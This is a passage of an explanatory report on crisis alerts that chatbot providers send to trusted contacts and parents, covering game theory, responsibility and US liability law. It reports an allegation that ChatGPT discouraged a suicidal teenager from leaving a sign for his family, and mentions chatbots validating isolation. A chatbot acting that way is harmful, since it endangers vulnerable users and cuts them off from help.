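This simplifies to *q*^(*N* − 1) = *K*/*U*, so *q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). The chance that nobody calls is *q*^*N*. If the burden of calling is a tenth of the call's value to each sibling, *K*/*U* is 0.1 and the results are as follows.

| Siblings who get the alert | Chance that each one calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 0% |
| **2** | 90% | 1% |
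| **3** | 68% | 3.2% |
| **5** | 44% | 5.6% |
| **10** | 23% | 7.7% |

More siblings make it less likely that anyone calls, because each relies on the others a little too much. They gain nothing from this, since in equilibrium each expects a payoff of *U* − *K*, the same as she would get by making the call.

The calculation assumes that the siblings decide at the same time without talking to each other, that they all find the call equally hard to make and care equally that someone makes it, and that one call is enough. Real families differ on every point. They have group chats, and one sister may live round the corner while a brother is in Australia. The model also assumes that everybody has read the alert, but the main reason for wanting a second contact is that the first may not have read it.

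The model is more useful for explaining why people hold back than for predicting how often they will. It fits the intercom experiment only roughly. If we choose *K*/*U* so that the model matches the 62% who reported the seizure when they believed one other person was listening, it predicts that 21% will report it when there are five listeners in total, with a 30% chance that nobody does. The actual figure was 31%, which implies about a 16% chance that nobody does. On the streets that Philpot and colleagues studied, someone was more likely to help when more people were present, the opposite of what the model predicts.

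According to *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, larger groups do worse even when their members are closely related. In the model, someone is more likely to act when the harm from failure is larger relative to the effort of acting. If the siblings think the call is worth 100 times the effort it takes, the chance that all five abstain falls from 5.6% to 0.3%. But if they think only one alert in ten is genuine, the call is worth a tenth as much to them on average, and the chance returns to 5.6%. More accurate alerts would therefore make it more likely that at least one of several recipients acts, and would also spare them needless worry.

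### One contact or several

The game also has equilibria in which the siblings behave differently from one another. If everyone knows that the eldest sister will call, the others have no reason to, and she has a reason to because nobody else will. This arrangement never fails in the model, but *Let George Do It* points out that the game has only one equilibrium in which everybody follows the same plan, the unreliable one in the table. To do better, the siblings need to know which of them should call.

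An order of call would tell the contacts who should respond first. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a lone contact responds in time on 70% of occasions, and on the rest she is asleep, on a plane or unable to face it. If the provider alerts a second person at the same moment and each knows about the other, both may become less likely to respond. Adding the second contact makes a response more likely only if each still responds more than 45% of the time. That seems likely, but in the intercom experiment, a second listener reduced each student's chance of helping before the victim's voice cut out from 85% to 62%, so he was no more likely to get help by then.

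If the provider instead alerts the second person only when the first hasn't responded, and each is as likely to respond as if they were the only contact, somebody responds 91% of the time. The response is delayed in the 30% of cases where the first contact fails. Alerting people in turn also protects the user's privacy better than alerting both at once, because the second person usually never learns of the crisis.

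If a contact doesn't respond to an alert, the provider might reasonably wait fifteen minutes before trying the next person when the reviewers think the danger is immediate, and longer when they don't. In the intercom experiment, nobody who hadn't reported the seizure within three minutes ever did. A contact's silence is harder to interpret, because she may be driving and call in half an hour. But the user gains little if the provider waits until morning, whether the contact is asleep or can't decide what to do.

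For this to work, the provider has to know whether somebody has acted, not just opened the message. A contact could tap a button to say that she is calling the user now, and the provider could ask her a little later whether she reached him. Without that follow-up, if a sister promised to call and got no answer, the alert would not reach the brother who has a key to the flat. Contacts should also be able to say right away that they can't call tonight, so that nobody waits for them.

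Telecare services, which answer the alarm pendants that many older people wear, commonly call relatives and neighbours one at a time until someone agrees to go. Apps that summon volunteers to a nearby cardiac arrest usually alert several at once, which makes sense when minutes count and an ambulance is coming anyway. Both methods are practical, as these services show, but a fall or a cardiac arrest is a much clearer emergency than a worrying chat. The clinicians in the Sona study also went in order, contacting the county crisis service when the emergency contact didn't answer.

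Until OpenAI offers more than one contact, a family can agree beforehand on who responds first and who responds next, if the user is willing to let a second person know.

### Whether the company does less

A provider can also leave safety to others. Once a mother receives alerts about her son, the provider may feel less need to improve what its chatbot says to him.

Some critics made this charge as soon as OpenAI announced parental controls. In Northeastern University's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls after a teen died by suicide*, Cansu Canca, director of the university's Responsible AI Practice, objected that "you as a user have to do the work now". She wanted OpenAI to fix the product instead of adding an alarm to it. Her colleague Annika Marie Schoene thought it would be fairly simple to make the chatbot refuse or delay answering questions about dangerous subjects. She also proposed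 a larger and harder change, letting users tell it in advance not to discuss certain topics. In *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families who testified to the US Senate about chatbots, said that OpenAI's approach "puts the onus on parents, not the companies". She added that many parents don't know their teenagers use ChatGPT at all.

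The charge is strongest when the chatbot contributes to the danger, such as by agreeing with a teenager that nobody else understands her. A parent can't fix the chatbot, and alerting one parent leaves other teenagers exposed to the same replies. The charge is weaker when the user was suicidal for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, because even a perfectly designed product can't sit with him through the night. Fixing the product isn't simple either, because a person in crisis may take a refusal as a rejection, as Kaveladze and colleagues argue.

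### Where the blame falls

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about who is blamed when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the gauge they relied on misled them, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that hid what the operators most needed to know, though early headlines blamed human error.

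Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to a startled crew. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that type, but not on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Decades of research have shown that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute. Google's self-driving car team gave up on designs that depended on this kind of handover because it didn't think it could solve the problem.

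An alert also passes responsibility to the contact. OpenAI aims to complete its review within an hour, and if it then sends the message, its system has worked as designed. Anything that goes wrong afterwards will look like the contact's failure, because she was warned and could have called. This is so even if the software missed three earlier conversations and the alert left out the fact that would have made her drive over.

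The comparison is imperfect because pilots and reactor operators are trained employees with a duty to act, whereas OpenAI tells contacts that they aren't responsible for the user's safety. Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the software rather than the operators. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and investigators had worked out the cause before the accidents became widely known. This suggests that a contact is most at risk of unfair blame when a death makes the news quickly and reporters learn about the alert before they learn how the system performed.

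Elish writes about how people assign blame in public, and courts may assign it differently. But she observes that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. For example, a mother who blames herself for reading an alert too late may never ask why it took nine hours to arrive.

### One layer among several

OpenAI responds to the charge by calling Trusted Contact "one of several layers of safeguards". It also lists its older crisis-line referrals and refusals, suggested breaks from long sessions, and better replies to people in distress, which it developed with more than 170 mental health experts. If all this works, the family's role is to catch what the other safeguards miss.

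Multiple safeguards protect people well if they fail independently. If three such safeguards each miss 20% of people in danger, all three together miss only 0.8%. But if all three depend on the same software to recognise danger, they may miss the same 20%, in which case adding a family member as a safeguard doesn't help those people. OpenAI hasn't explained how much its safeguards rely on the same detection software.

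The disputed test of ChatGPT's teen mode gives some reason for concern because, according to ABC News, both the parent alerts and the support for teenagers in crisis failed to work as intended. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that the chatbot didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Unfinished account linking could explain the missing alerts, but it is a less obvious explanation for the unreliable referrals.

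Other evidence favours OpenAI. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that when Common Sense Media tested the parent alerts in November 2025, they took between 24 and more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came. The two alerts its testers received after the August 2026 launch arrived within an hour. Two alerts are a tiny sample, but OpenAI would have had little reason to speed them up if it were simply passing the work to parents.

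### Evidence that could settle it

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that he would like to know how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them, and how long they spend on each one. OpenAI says that full-time employees review everything it flags before alerting a parent, and that it has enough of them. The figures Golin wants would let anyone check whether it does. In the earlier example, detection software would flag about 113,000 chats a week if 1% of users had a trusted contact. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 235 full-time employees. If the number of alerts doubled while the number of reviewers stayed the same, either the company would be reviewing less carefully or it would have had a lot of spare capacity before.

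Default settings are also evidence of how much a company relies on parents. Golin wants providers to start every teenager on the most protective settings and let parents loosen them, because most parents never use the controls they have. OpenAI automatically puts users it believes to be under 18 into its teen mode, which supports its claim that it doesn't rely on parents alone, but alerts still require linked accounts. Engadget also cites a test of 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, in which 51 either didn't work as described or were hard to use. A company can still cite a safeguard after something goes wrong, even if it put that safeguard where few people would find it.

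Golin also wants providers to try alerts on a smaller group first and find out whether the teenagers end up better off. The accuracy of the alerts wouldn't show that, since even an accurate alert can lead to a terrible conversation at home.

Users who have nobody to alert may best show whether families add to a company's own protections or replace them. If families are an extra layer, these users should be at least as well protected as they were before alerts existed, and their protection should keep improving. It will stagnate if families are a substitute, while the company adds features for parents and friends. OpenAI didn't tell Engadget what, if anything, it does when it flags a teenager over an eating disorder and the teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's. A chatbot that declines to help such a user because no contact is on file would be acting like the students who assumed that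 someone else would go.

People on different sides of the debate over regulation see a need for this kind of information. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork, and prefers parental controls, targeted safeguards and transparency. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants binding duties because companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, but it also calls for publicly reported results. Without waiting for the debate to be settled, OpenAI could publish how many alerts it sent last quarter, how long each took, and how many of the people it flagged had no one to alert.

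## Who is legally responsible if an alert fails or is ignored?

In most of the United States, a woman who ignores an alert about her adult brother has broken no law. She could be legally responsible if he were her 15-year-old son, if she lived in France, or if she had begun to help and left him worse off. The provider has more reason to fear a lawsuit, but no court appears to have decided what a chatbot company owes to people who relied on its alerts. For now, responsibility depends on older rules about rescuers, therapists and products, which vary by state, and on new statutes that mostly concern children.

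### No general duty to rescue

American law treats failing to help someone differently from harming them. Under section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, realising that somebody needs help doesn't by itself create a duty to provide it. A strong swimmer can watch a stranger drown without being liable to the stranger's family. Many people find this shocking, but a general duty to help would require juries to decide, after a death, which of the people who knew of the danger should have done more.

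The main exceptions depend on relationships. Hotels owe some protection to their guests, and jailers to their prisoners. Parents have to take reasonable steps to protect their young children, and a parent who ignores a serious danger to a child's life can face criminal charges for neglect. Friends and adult siblings normally have no such duty, though some courts have found one between husband and wife. An alert therefore matters more to a linked parent's legal position than to a trusted contact's, because the parent already has a duty to protect the child and the alert is a dated record that the parent knew the child might be in danger.

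In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to a psychiatrist. Kenneth Nally had told pastors at his church after a suicide attempt that he was sorry he had survived. He later took his own life, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him. The court worried that such a duty could deter people from seeking help, for fear of being hospitalised against their will. A trusted contact doesn't offer counselling at all, so a Californian court would probably be at least as reluctant to impose a duty on her.

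A few American states require people to help. In Vermont, someone who knows that another person faces grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance if they can do so safely and nobody else is helping. The maximum fine for failing to help is $100. Minnesota's duty applies to people at the scene of an emergency, which probably excludes a sister who receives an alert in another town.

Several European countries are stricter. In France, a person who deliberately fails to help someone in danger, when they could have acted or called for help without risk, faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. In Germany, the maximum is one year in prison or a fine. Prosecutors must prove that the person knew of the danger, and an alert marked as possibly mistaken is weaker evidence than a phone call in which their brother describes a plan.

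People sometimes confuse these duties with *Good Samaritan laws*, which protect people who choose to help. California's law covers anyone who, in good faith and without pay, gives medical or nonmedical care at the scene of an emergency, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm wilfully. Legislators extended it to nonmedical care after a 2008 ruling left a woman open to a lawsuit for pulling a colleague out of a crashed car. A sister who drives to her brother's flat could fairly claim this protection. If she helps him by phone instead, it is less clear that she is "at the scene".

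### What accepting the invitation changes

A person with no duty to help can acquire one by taking on the task. Under section 323 of the Restatement, someone who takes on a service they should recognise as necessary for another person's safety must use reasonable care, even if unpaid. They are liable if their carelessness increases the risk, or if the other person comes to harm because of relying on them.

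It seems unlikely that a sister takes on a legal duty to her brother just by accepting OpenAI's invitation to be his contact. The Restatement leaves open whether a bare promise is enough to create one. The best argument for a duty is that her brother relied on her acceptance. His account allows only one contact, so by accepting she took a place that could have gone to a friend who might have answered an alert. But OpenAI tells her that she isn't responsible for his safety and tells him not to rely on the feature alone, so a court would struggle to find that he reasonably relied on her for protection.

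The disclaimer helps her because it is evidence of what she agreed to do. But OpenAI can't decide for a court whether she owed her brother anything, and it can't give up a claim that belongs to his family. It also can't release a mother from her duties as a parent or exempt a contact in Lyon from French criminal law. A lawyer could also cite the passage in OpenAI's guidance that contacts aren't *solely* responsible to argue that they share some responsibility, though that argument is probably weak.

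### Doing nothing and stopping halfway

Suppose a man's sister reads an alert about him, decides he is exaggerating, and does nothing, and he dies that night. In most American states, his family would have no legal claim against her. If she were instead the linked parent of a 15-year-old, a prosecutor or a court could ask whether ignoring the alert was reasonable, given what else she knew about the child.

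Now suppose she rings him, he is curt, and she gives up. According to the Restatement's commentary on section 323, a person who helps for free may normally stop at any time, unless the help has left the other person worse off than before. One unsuccessful call probably hasn't left him worse off.

It would be different if his flatmate had been about to sit with him, but she told the flatmate to go out because she was driving over, then turned back without telling anyone. A court could well find her liable for taking away that help, although she was free not to get involved at all. A contact who can't continue is therefore safest, legally and morally, if she tells the people counting on her or calls the emergency services before she stops.

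### What a family has to prove against a provider

In a *negligence* claim, the family must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the death by that failure. In a *strict product liability* claim, they must prove that a defect in the product or the lack of an adequate warning caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, explains that the parents of Adam Raine make both kinds of argument, including that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. California courts can also find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

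An alert system has features of both a product and a service. If a software fault loses a flagged conversation, that looks like a product defect. If a trained reviewer reads the conversation and wrongly decides it is harmless, that looks more like a careless service, and the family would probably have to prove negligence.

Causation is harder to prove when the harm is suicide. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an *intervening cause*, a later and deliberate act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions when the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or prison does, or had caused the mental condition that led to the suicide. Many courts now put more weight on whether the defendant could have foreseen the death. If a company's software had flagged a user as suicidal, the company would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have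 foreseen that user's suicide.

The provider might argue instead that the contact broke the causal chain by ignoring the alert. Section 452 of the Restatement makes that a weak defence in most cases. When one person's negligence creates a danger, someone else's failure to prevent the harm doesn't normally excuse the first person, unless the duty to prevent it has passed entirely to the other. OpenAI would struggle to argue that its duty had passed to the contact, because its disclaimer told her she wasn't responsible.

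### Therapists and universities

The best-known American case on the duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held the student briefly and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the potential victim.

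In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a Californian appeal court refused to extend a therapist's duty to warn to the family of a suicidal patient. The parents of a woman who had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have told them of the danger. The court gave more weight to confidentiality when the only person at risk was the patient. A psychiatrist still has to take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide, but those steps don't automatically include telling the patient's parents.

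If even a psychiatrist doesn't have to tell the family, a chatbot company can argue that it doesn't either. But a psychiatrist can protect the patient in other ways, such as seeing her more often or arranging a hospital bed. A chatbot company has fewer options, so an alert is a larger part of what it could reasonably do.

Massachusetts's highest court came closer to requiring an alert in *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018). It held that a university has a limited duty to act when it actually knows that a student has recently attempted suicide or has said they intend to. If the student refuses care, reasonable steps may include notifying the student's emergency contact. The court found that MIT didn't have that knowledge and wasn't liable.

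OpenAI's reviewers sometimes read that sort of statement, so a family could argue that the company is in the same position as the university. OpenAI could reply that a university houses and supervises a limited number of students, while it has more than a billion users whom it never meets. A court would have to decide whether knowing about the statement is enough to make OpenAI responsible without the kind of relationship a university has with its students.

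### *Raine v. OpenAI* and related cases

The Raines' central factual claim is about what OpenAI knew. According to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026), they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, some with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended a session nor alerted his parents. They also allege that OpenAI designed its crisis-service referrals to be easy to bypass and removed a safeguard that would have automatically ended conversations about self-harm. Their claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

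In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Besides the referrals, it pointed to suicidal thoughts Adam had had for years before he used ChatGPT, and to its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid using the product for self-harm. It also partly blamed other people for failing to respond to obvious signs of his distress. Adam had told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his appeals for help.

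That last defence concerns what the family and others could have noticed. In California, juries can divide fault among several people, and a parent's share can reduce what that parent recovers. However, the Raines' complaint alleges that when Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something where a family member would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. That would make it hard for the company to blame his parents for missing the sign.

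Alerts would change this argument in future cases. The Raines received none, so OpenAI can only point to signs that people around Adam might have seen. If a linked parent does get an alert, it helps the family by showing that the provider recognised the danger, but it may also help the provider by showing when the parent learned of it. The most important facts in the case could be when the software flagged the chat, when the reviewer approved the alert and when the parent opened it.

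No court had decided by the start of December 2026 whether OpenAI was liable. On 30 January, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, coordinated the Raines' case with about a dozen others. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the cases would pause until they had a trial judge. Coordination lets one judge handle shared issues, such as the exchange of documents, and doesn't imply that any of the cases is strong. The group has since grown to 33, including a case concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

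In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and was willing to treat the app as a product. Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the company was at fault.

Two cases about violence against others suggest that OpenAI's liability may depend heavily on what it knew. Federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a lawsuit over a murder and suicide while the state cases continued. He reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's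 Crimes* reports that, in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. It would be much harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have known a user's plans if its reviewers had read that user's messages.

### Can a promised alert create a duty?

A provider that offers alerts has undertaken a service much more clearly than a contact who accepts an invitation, because it asks people to set the feature up, monitors their conversations and employs reviewers. Section 323 would apply to the user. Section 324A covers a service provided to one person to protect another, which fits alerts that a company sends to a mother about her son. Under that section, the company can be liable for carelessness if the mother relied on the service and her son came to harm as a result, for instance because she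 had stopped checking on him at night.

A federal appeals court has let a claim over a broken safety promise proceed. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, told users that it would ban bullies and reveal who they were. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after other users harassed him, and his family alleged that the company had ignored requests to keep that promise. In 2024, the court allowed the family's misrepresentation claims but rejected their product liability claims under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Nhando notes that it is still unclear whether Section 230 also covers what a company's own chatbot writes.

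OpenAI's warnings not to depend on Trusted Contact alone would help the company by making reliance less reasonable, but they don't protect it from every claim. California courts don't enforce agreements that excuse a company from liability for gross negligence, and makers of consumer products generally can't use a disclaimer to avoid strict liability for injuries. A minor can also usually cancel a contract, including its limits on liability.

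Suppose OpenAI's software flags a man's conversation at ten in the evening, and ChatGPT warns him that OpenAI may notify his sister. He dies at three in the morning, and the reviewer doesn't approve the alert until seven. OpenAI says only that it strives to finish its review in under an hour, so missing that target isn't negligent in itself. A jury would want to know why the review was late, because an unforeseeable breakdown is easier to excuse than a decision to have one person review thousands of flags overnight.

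The family could also argue that the warning left him worse off than if the feature hadn't existed, because he might have waited for his sister to call when he would otherwise have rung her himself.

Causation would be the hardest part to prove, because they would have to show that a prompt alert would *more likely than not* have saved him, meaning a chance above 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an 80% chance that his sister would have read the alert in time, an 80% chance that she would then have reached him, and a 60% chance that reaching him would have prevented his death. Multiplied together, these give a 38% chance that the alert would have saved him, so the claim would fail even if the delay was inexcusable. If she can prove that she was awake and lived next door, the first two chances approach 100% and the overall chance approaches 60%, which is enough. Some states compensate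 families for the loss of a smaller chance in medical cases, but California courts have refused to.

### Laws that require a referral

Most of the new statutes require a provider to direct the user to crisis services, which many chatbots already did. California's Senate Bill 243, which came into force on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a service such as a crisis line. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. A person harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

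New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, likewise requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. By mid-2026, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws, all of which require a referral. Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people. Several laws haven't taken effect yet. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives January 2027 for Oregon and Washington and July 2027 for Idaho and Nebraska. Oregon, like California, lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation.

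These laws use the term *companion chatbot* for systems that can sustain something like a relationship with the user. They usually exempt tools for customer service or office work. Perkins Coie warns that the distinction isn't always clear for systems that do many things, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT may or may not be covered, depending on the law's wording.

None of these referral duties requires a company to contact an adult user's friends or relatives. OpenAI offers Trusted Contact voluntarily and could probably withdraw it without breaching those duties.

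### Duties to tell a parent

Children are the exception. On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill had passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported it. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law gives them more choice than that.

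From 1 July 2027, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires an operator to do at least one of two things once it decides that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line. A company that provides a button for calling 988 can therefore comply without telling the parent, even if their accounts are linked.

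The duty to tell a parent is firmer after harm has happened. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, unless it already has. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

Earlier drafts set a fixed deadline for alerts and defined danger more broadly. In April, a parallel bill, AB 2023, would have required notice to a linked parent within 24 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). By the summer, AB 2023 and SB 1119 both had a 12-hour limit. AB 2023 never became law. The Senate moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026), and SB 1119 went ahead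 without a fixed limit.

The change was partly a concession to the companies, but the final version also added an exception for children's safety, so an operator has no duty to notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. "As soon as practicable" could also mean much less than 12 hours, and it should when the danger is imminent. OpenAI's published steps for parent alerts don't include telling the teenager when it notifies a parent, so OpenAI will need to add that step in California if it relies on alerts to comply.

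Families can sue under this law for actual harm if an operator breaks the rules on crisis response. They can't use it to sue an operator for offering a crisis line instead of sending an alert, because both are lawful. They also can't use it to enforce the duty to notify a parent after serious harm. Public prosecutors can enforce that duty, with penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can still bring other claims, such as negligence.

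One weakness is that the duty depends on what the operator "determines". A company that looked less carefully would find fewer imminent threats and have fewer parents to notify. The law partly counters this by requiring risk assessments and, for the largest companies, independent audits, with the first audits due by January 2029.

### The federal bills

Senator Jon Husted wants a stricter national rule. His 2025 CHAT Act would have required companies to inform a parent immediately of any conversation involving suicidal thoughts. He and Senator Andy Kim introduced a new version in 2026, the *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0*. It would let a minor open an account only if the company had contact details for a parent, and would require the company to notify the parent "without unreasonable delay" if the minor expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a chatbot designed for companionship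 or emotional support.

This bill doesn't require the danger to be imminent and doesn't offer a crisis line as an alternative. It would reach many children whom Adam's Law misses, including those who never linked an account. But it has no exception for a parent who is the cause of the danger, so it would alert the father of a girl who had just told the chatbot she wanted to die because of him. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it, and families would get no new right to sue.

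The CHATBOT Act, which Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues introduced in April 2026, would require family accounts for children under 13 and allow them for teenagers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* says parents would get tools to "easily monitor, analyze, and understand" a child's chatbot use. Nhando describes this as access to logs after the fact and points out that the bill doesn't require a company to notify anyone during a crisis. A parent could therefore have the right to read a conversation but not be told to look at it.

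A third bill, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from using AI companions and also has no provision for notifying parents. It had advanced furthest by late May 2026, when a committee had approved it unanimously and it was awaiting a vote in the full Senate.

| Law or bill | Refer the user to crisis services | Tell a parent | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 243** | Yes | No | In force since January 2026 |
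| **New York companion law** | Yes | No | In force since November 2025 |
| **California SB 1119 (Adam's Law)** | Yes | One of two options before harm; required after serious harm, where practicable | Signed September 2026; main duties start July 2027 |
| **California AB 2023** | Yes | Linked parents, within 12 hours | Inactive since August 2026 |
| **CHAT Act 2.0** | Yes, for companion and therapy chatbots | Yes, without unreasonable delay | Introduced in 2026 |
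| **CHATBOT Act** | No | No; parents get monitoring tools | Introduced April 2026 |
| **GUARD Act** | No | No; bans minors from AI companions | Approved in committee April 2026 |

### Trusted contacts at a stockbroker

American stockbrokers have used trusted contacts for longer than chatbot companies, and under more detailed rules. Since February 2018, FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, has required firms under Rule 4512 to make reasonable efforts to get the name of an adult they can contact about each individual customer's account. The rule is mainly meant to protect older customers from fraud and the effects of dementia. A customer may refuse to name anyone and still open the account.

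The firm may tell the contact about the account to deal with possible financial exploitation. It may also ask her about the customer's whereabouts and health, or whether someone holds a power of attorney. She can't trade, withdraw money or make decisions for the customer, and she doesn't get access to the account by being named. Like OpenAI's contact, she can receive information but not give instructions. OpenAI needs its contact's agreement, but a broker doesn't, and it doesn't have to tell her that the customer has named her.

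Under a companion rule, 2165, the broker can also put a temporary hold on a payment or trade if it reasonably suspects exploitation of a customer aged 65 or over, or of a younger adult who can't protect their own interests. The hold can last up to 55 business days if the broker's review supports its suspicions and it has reported the matter to the authorities. The broker normally has to notify the trusted contact within two business days, unless it suspects that the contact is taking the money. OpenAI's published steps for adult alerts contain no similar exception.

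Unlike a broker, which can freeze money while it waits for a relative to call back, a chatbot company can't pause a suicidal crisis. But the duty to ask customers for a contact would be easy to apply to chatbot companies. A broker has to ask when a customer opens an account, usually long before anything goes wrong, whereas ChatGPT users may never learn that Trusted Contact exists. Reliable figures on how many brokerage customers name someone are hard to find, and FINRA's examiners have found that some firms made no reasonable attempt to ask.
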